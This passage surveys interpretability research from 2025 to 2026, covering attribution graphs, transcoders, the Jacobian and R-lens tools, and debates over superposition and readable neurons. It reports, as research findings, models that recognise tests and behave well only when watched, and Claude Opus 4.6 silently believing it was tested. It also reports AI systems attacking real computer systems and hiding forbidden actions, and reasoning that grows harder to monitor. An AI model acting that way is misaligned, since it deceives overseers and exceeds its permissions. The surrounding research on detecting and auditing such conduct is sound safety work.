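On 29 May 2025, nine weeks after the paper, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, and the version on Neuronpedia to Decode Research. The library ran by default on TransformerLens, which a former Anthropic employee created, and its first graphs of Gemma, a model from Anthropic's competitor Google, used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

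The standard demonstration asks a model to complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly by way of features for Texas. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The method works as follows:

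1. Run the prompt through the model and record which features are active at each token.
2. Choose the outputs to explain. By default these are the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if they already account for 95% of the probability.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. These determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Also fix the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Each feature's pre-activation is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph.
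4. Calculate every contribution as the source's strength times the strength of its connection to the target. These are the graph's arrows. If a Texas feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the arrow is worth 2. The prompt's tokens and the CLT's errors also have arrows leading out of them.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. Anthropic's default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
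6. Label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.

The Gemma graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". To test this interpretation, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for Oakland and found California features in it. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their strength in the Oakland run. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports a similar test in which suppressing the Texas features made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" features instead made it answer "Texas".

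These tests are good evidence that Gemma uses the Texas features, but they do not show that it always needs them. Gemma's graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Circuit-tracer greatly reduced the resources needed for such experiments. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open software for finding feature circuits had handled up to 2 billion. Researchers can run it on Gemma-2-2B using Google Colab's free machines, or use it on Neuronpedia without writing code. Neuronpedia users had made over 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

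### The joint study of August 2025

Anthropic's staff also spent a lot of time helping other groups implement the method, according to Lin. The result was *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint study by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues count three implementations besides Anthropic's internal one: circuit-tracer, a separate EleutherAI library called Attribute, and private code at Goodfire. Researchers used these to reproduce many of the original findings, but on small models, whose behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's.

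Four teams divided the work of training and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. In the main comparison, they trained each design on GPT-2 Small with 100 million tokens, then made graphs for 260 prompts. They gave each design a replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that they could trace to the prompt's tokens rather than to the transcoder's errors. A higher score is better.

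| Design | What is different | Result on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | Each feature writes to one layer | Worse than a CLT, but not dramatically |
| CLT | Each feature can write to several layers | Generally the best |
| Per-layer with skip connection | Adds a simple linear path alongside the features | Copies more accurately, but usually scores lower |
| Incremental CLT | Shares decoders between layers to save memory | About the same as per-layer |

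The CLTs did better even though they had only a quarter as many features per layer, a limit that kept the total number of parameters roughly equal. The skip connection's result shows that a more accurate copy does not always give a better graph. Likewise, in another experiment, further training made one transcoder's predictions more like GPT-2's, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

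Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, who later co-wrote circuit-tracer, and two colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes using a CLT with about 590,000 features to find relevant ones without the earlier study's laborious experiments.

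But these features made the mechanism look messier. One of the most influential promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task, and also fired on the "and" in "pros and cons". Some of the mess may come from Goodfire choosing its features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna's team had combined many. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the way training rewards sparse transcoders, in which case the graph partly reflects the transcoders rather than GPT-2.

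The joint study found a similar problem with addition. Other researchers had evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead showed features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, the errors were so large that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

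### New tools and results in 2026

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, a graph also shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Anthropic published a way to trace this in July 2025, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model when the joint study came out. OpenMOSS, a research group in China, has since built its own version, which replaces the attention steps with sparse features as well. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show which pairs of features lead the model to attend from one token to another.

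The same post links to a draft replication of a paper on emotion concepts in Claude that Anthropic had published less than three weeks earlier. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field, tried to replicate the paper on six open models using software he had written for repeating interpretability papers.

Training CLTs has remained difficult for outsiders. Anthropic published advice on how to do it but not its training code, and the activations can take up tens of terabytes. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer an open library that compresses these activations, in one case from about 20 terabytes to 4. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, on one machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips. To their knowledge, this was the first open software to train CLTs on a model of that size, but that looks doubtful because the joint study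 had released a CLT for the same model in 2025, along with EleutherAI's training library. CLT-Forge's advantage is that it combines training, labelling and graphs in one package.

The most substantial new result with circuit-tracer came from an Anthropic Fellows project. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether open models plan ahead, as Claude seems to. Anthropic had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, it picks a rhyme such as "rabbit" early and builds the line towards it. Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict standard, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

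They began with sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they traced, the two smallest always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got over 80% of the "an" cases right, and its graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for "an". Switching off such features made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got the article wrong.

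In poetry, however, the largest model met only the first half of the standard. It rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line could make it switch to a new rhyme, but the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The larger Qwen models did plan more, so scale may explain the difference from Claude. The study can't confirm this because suitable transcoders did not exist for open models larger than these.

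### The Jacobian lens and its successors

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a quicker way to see which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It builds on the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, which gives a list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. This works badly if the middle layers represent information differently from the last layer.

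The J-lens translates a middle layer's activations into the terms of a later layer before converting them into a ranked list of tokens. It does this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the later layer changes when each number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Anthropic averages this table over many texts and positions, then multiplies the activations by it.

Neuronpedia had a public version within four days, compared with nine weeks for attribution graphs. Anthropic also asked for a public review of its paper, and the review appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Another post there, *J-Lens*, reported a failed replication on GPT-2. GPT-2 is old and small, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the method works on current models.

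The J-lens often gives meaningless tokens in early layers. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes this to errors that build up as the calculation works back from the last layer. Its method, the R-lens, treats some of the model's more erratic terms as constants during that calculation, including the rescaling factors that attribution graphs also hold fixed. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly all the models, removing the direction the R-lens found for an intermediate concept like "Japan" also hurt accuracy more than removing the J-lens's direction did.

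Anthropic then adopted the outsiders' improvement. In October 2026 Kola Ayonrinde, leading an Anthropic Fellows project with Lindsey, released the J++ lens, which uses the R-lens's method of calculation. It also sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. That comparison comes from the project's own tests, but outsiders can check it on open models because the code and trained lenses for both the J++ lens and the R-lens are public.

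## What do other groups dispute in Anthropic's methods and claims?

Some of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's methods helped develop them. In 2024 the debate was mainly about whether sparse autoencoders were useful for safety. By late 2026 it had expanded to include superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

### The charge of overselling

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would do, each with a probability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month and, by Casper's count, did three of the ten things. He credited it with giving proofs of concept for a useful type of task, because it found features relevant to safety, but not with finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods can.

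Casper then scored the paper. For each thing on his list, the paper gained 1 − p if it did it and lost p if it didn't, where p was the probability he had given it. The total was −0.74, and he wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. But the shortfall was small. The total equals the number of things done minus the number expected, so Casper had expected about 3.74 and got 3. Those three were the only things on the list he had thought more likely than not.

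He called the experiments brilliant, but his main complaint was that Anthropic kept showing hand-picked examples instead of testing its methods against simpler ones on practical tasks. He also thought the paper neglected earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to stand for one thing on one set of texts and something else on another. He had begun to worry that "safety washing", or doing research to look safe, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

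Some readers thought this went too far. One said that Anthropic's researchers had been plain about how much remained unsolved, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was to blame for telling policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Casper agreed that the team had been careful about this, but thought that sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had encouraged the misconception. Another reader asked whether changing Claude's behaviour by turning features up and down counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers should have chosen the changes in advance and compared the results with other ways of making them. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because a sparse autoencoder needs so much computing power before it can be used for any edits. A third reader defended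 the paper's focus on size, because outsiders could run some of the missing tests but could not run the method on a model as large as Claude.

Casper was right that the paper lacked baselines. His suspicion of safety washing is harder to assess because it concerns Anthropic's motives. A team that sincerely cared about safety might also have tried the method on a large model before testing its uses.

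He also objected that Anthropic did not take part in peer review, which might have caught some of these problems. The team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic asks readers to treat its short updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team asks for comments, as it did from Nanda in 2023, but no independent editor can hold a paper back or insist on another experiment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared in May 2026 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers that does not peer-review them either.

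Members of the team sometimes publish in journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field for a peer-reviewed journal, and its co-authors included three Anthropic researchers and Casper himself. Peer review of a survey is a less demanding test than peer review of the team's own experiments. Still, Anthropic is hardly unusual in publishing outside peer review. Casper made his complaint in a blog post, and Google DeepMind and Goodfire published their main criticisms of the field's methods on forums and company websites.

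Two years after Casper's post, Anthropic reported a comparison much closer to what he had asked for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The researchers gave this method to AI agents asked to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with baseline tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The team also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. They released code and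 trained versions for open models, so outsiders can test the claim. The results do not vindicate sparse autoencoders, the method Casper criticised, because natural language autoencoders are a different method.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and got disappointing results. One task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, which is usually done with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. The team expected a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than one built on the raw activations. It reasoned that because people can read the features, the probe should pick up the concept and not some quirk of the examples. In March 2025 the team reported that this expectation was mostly wrong, and it gave sparse autoencoders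 a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders had also done poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published on 1 December 2025, explains why this took so long to discover. For much of 2024 the team had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they copied activations with a given number of active features, a measure on which its own JumpReLU design had done well. A perfect copy would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat better imperfect copy was good for. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the method could make any activation readable.

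The team therefore gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a test on today's models that tracks progress, and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example came from Anthropic, and Nanda began with it again in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a "steering vector" for the model's awareness of being tested, using the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

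This was a success for Anthropic's team but not for sparse autoencoders, its best-known method. They did no better than a vector from two prompts, despite the work that had gone into using them to find cleaner directions. The 8% figure also calls for some caution, because subtracting a vector can disturb a model in other ways. Google DeepMind describes telling real effects from side effects as a core difficulty of such work.

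The team still thought sparse autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommended making a dataset for it. The team did not call for an end to the more ambitious work, but it saw no sign that the copying errors would go away. It also named other obstacles, including self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, the rest can compensate, which hides what that part was doing.

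Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's TopK paper, took the opposite side, arguing for what he called an ambitious vision of interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that research should be grounded in real behaviour, but argues that each side has missed something.

A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had historically been to understand networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of bad behaviour. It also does basic research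 on how models think and generalise.

One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to find out what they were thinking. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", changing a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

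The two teams now have similar priorities, but they explain the change differently. Google DeepMind dwells on its disappointment with ambitious interpretability, while Lindsey leads with safety staff's growing demand for help. Google DeepMind modeled its approach on Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5, so the influence ran at least partly from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

### Circuits without transcoders

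Transluce questioned whether researchers need to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find circuits. In late 2025, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Transluce traced circuits directly through a language model's MLP neurons and found that these could be about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. The team also repeated Anthropic's test in which a model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

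This approach avoids two of the main difficulties with Anthropic's attribution graphs. Researchers don't have to train a transcoder, which has been a serious obstacle outside the large companies, and there are no copying errors, because the neurons are part of the model. But one transcoder feature can sum up what many neurons do across several layers, and it may be easier to label. Even if a small set of neurons controls an answer, people may not be able to say what each one means.

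### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable and that the field had been wrong about superposition. The essay, which he wrote for Goodfire, partly retracts his work with Chris Olah.

His figures for language models refer to "poles", a term that needs some explanation. In many recent models, a neuron works like this:

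a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

output = a w

Here x is the neuron's input, and g, u and w are lists of numbers fixed in training. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the gate's value is 2 and the second factor is −1.5, then a is −3 and the neuron adds −3w to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has two poles, one that adds w and one that subtracts it.

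In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies rated neurons as far less interpretable. A human rater in *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

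These percentages are not directly comparable because the models, tools and standards all changed. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. He also counts poles, so a neuron could have a single clear job at each pole and still do two unrelated things.

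Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from the old image model Inception v1. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it, and they used the circuit to introduce superposition in *Zoom In*. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. He also now says that the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

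He also retrained Inception v1 with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not start combining unrelated things. This is hard to reconcile with the superposition hypothesis, under which a shortage of neurons should make neurons combine unrelated concepts.

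Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of existing neurons. A commenter replied that researchers could therefore trace circuits without first training "a bunch of transcoders".

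Many people online were enthusiastic about the essay, but several prominent researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays their objections from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

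Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone might know what almost every neuron does and still have no idea how millions of them together produce a lie or a line of code. Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions those neurons write to must overlap there. Cammarata's case is strongest against the original examples from image models and weaker as a general claim about language models. Anthropic's team had allowed for some of this in 2024, when it said that superposition might be disproved and still be useful.

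### Testing the neuron claims

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also sorted each neuron's activations by the circuits it was part of. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though the researchers accept that some are polysemantic.

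They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text to make the neuron fire | Fired more strongly than on anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens |

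The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a rough idea of a neuron's topic is often enough to rule out a random passage. The second is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures the neuron's role in the model, but it covers only strong activations.

The finding about weak activations depends a good deal on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had kept about 7.8%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, which are not mixtures of experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining one prediction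 involves more of them. This is a useful check on Goodfire's first claim, though it does not test whether the neurons are readable.

Another objection concerns the texts used in such tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites the hope in Anthropic's 2021 framework paper that interpretability would help people anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where those problems arise.

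Some support for Goodfire's position has come from within Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), a project done through the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

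This figure depends on a narrower definition of polysemanticity than the usual one. It would exclude a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, but never both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers compared neurons with trained tools on the kind of practical task Casper had wanted. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed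 to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.
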